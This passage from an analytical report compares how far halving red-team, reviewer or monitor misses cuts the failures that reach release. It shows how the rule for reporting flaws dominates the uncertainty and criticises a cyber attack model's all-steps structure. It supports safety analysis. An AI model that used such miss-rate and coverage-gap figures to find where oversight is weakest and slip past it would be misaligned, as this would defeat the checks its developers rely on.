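| Halve the red team's misses | 1.9 | $316,000 | 1.9 | $316,000 |
| Halve the reviewers' misses | 1.9 | $526,000 | 2.9 | $351,000 |
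| Halve the monitor's misses | 0.9 | $389,000 | 3.2 | $111,000 |
| Halve the monitor's coverage gap | 0.9 | $300,000 | 3.2 | $86,000 |

If both teams must report a flaw, improving one team achieves little because flaws the other team misses still get through. More flaws reach the monitor, so improving the monitor prevents over three times as many failures. The two options were close before, but improving the monitor is now clearly the better choice.

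An analyst who doesn't know the rule can treat it as another uncertain input and draw a rule at random in each simulation run, much as Barrett and Baum suggested running their model with both kinds of gate. If the analyst gives the stricter rule a 20% chance, the choice of rule has a first-order index of about 63%, meaning it accounts for more of the variance than the four miss and coverage figures combined.

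The cyber model lacks the same check. Its structure assumes that an attack fails unless every step succeeds completely, and the researchers acknowledge that this ignores partial success and steps that help an attacker but aren't essential. Their uncertainty indices cover the four factors within that structure, so they don't measure how much the results depend on the structure itself.

Adding detail doesn't reliably fix a doubtful structure. Murray and colleagues explain that smaller steps are easier to estimate and show more clearly where a safeguard would help. However, an expert who estimates whether attackers will get into a network can draw on everything known about past break-ins, including methods nobody has listed, and splitting the question into named methods leaves those out. Experts may also imagine different attacks when they estimate each step, so the combined numbers may correspond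 to an attack that none of them had in mind. Murray and colleagues recommend splitting a step only until an expert can estimate it, and keeping it whole if data exist for the overall outcome but not for the ways of reaching it.

Structural questions sometimes take the least work to answer. Measuring the monitor's miss probability takes hundreds of test events, whereas the developer's engineers can probably say in a few minutes what they do with a flaw that only one team has reported. Checking their answer against the repair records would be worthwhile, since a backlog could leave flaws with a single report unrepaired until after release.
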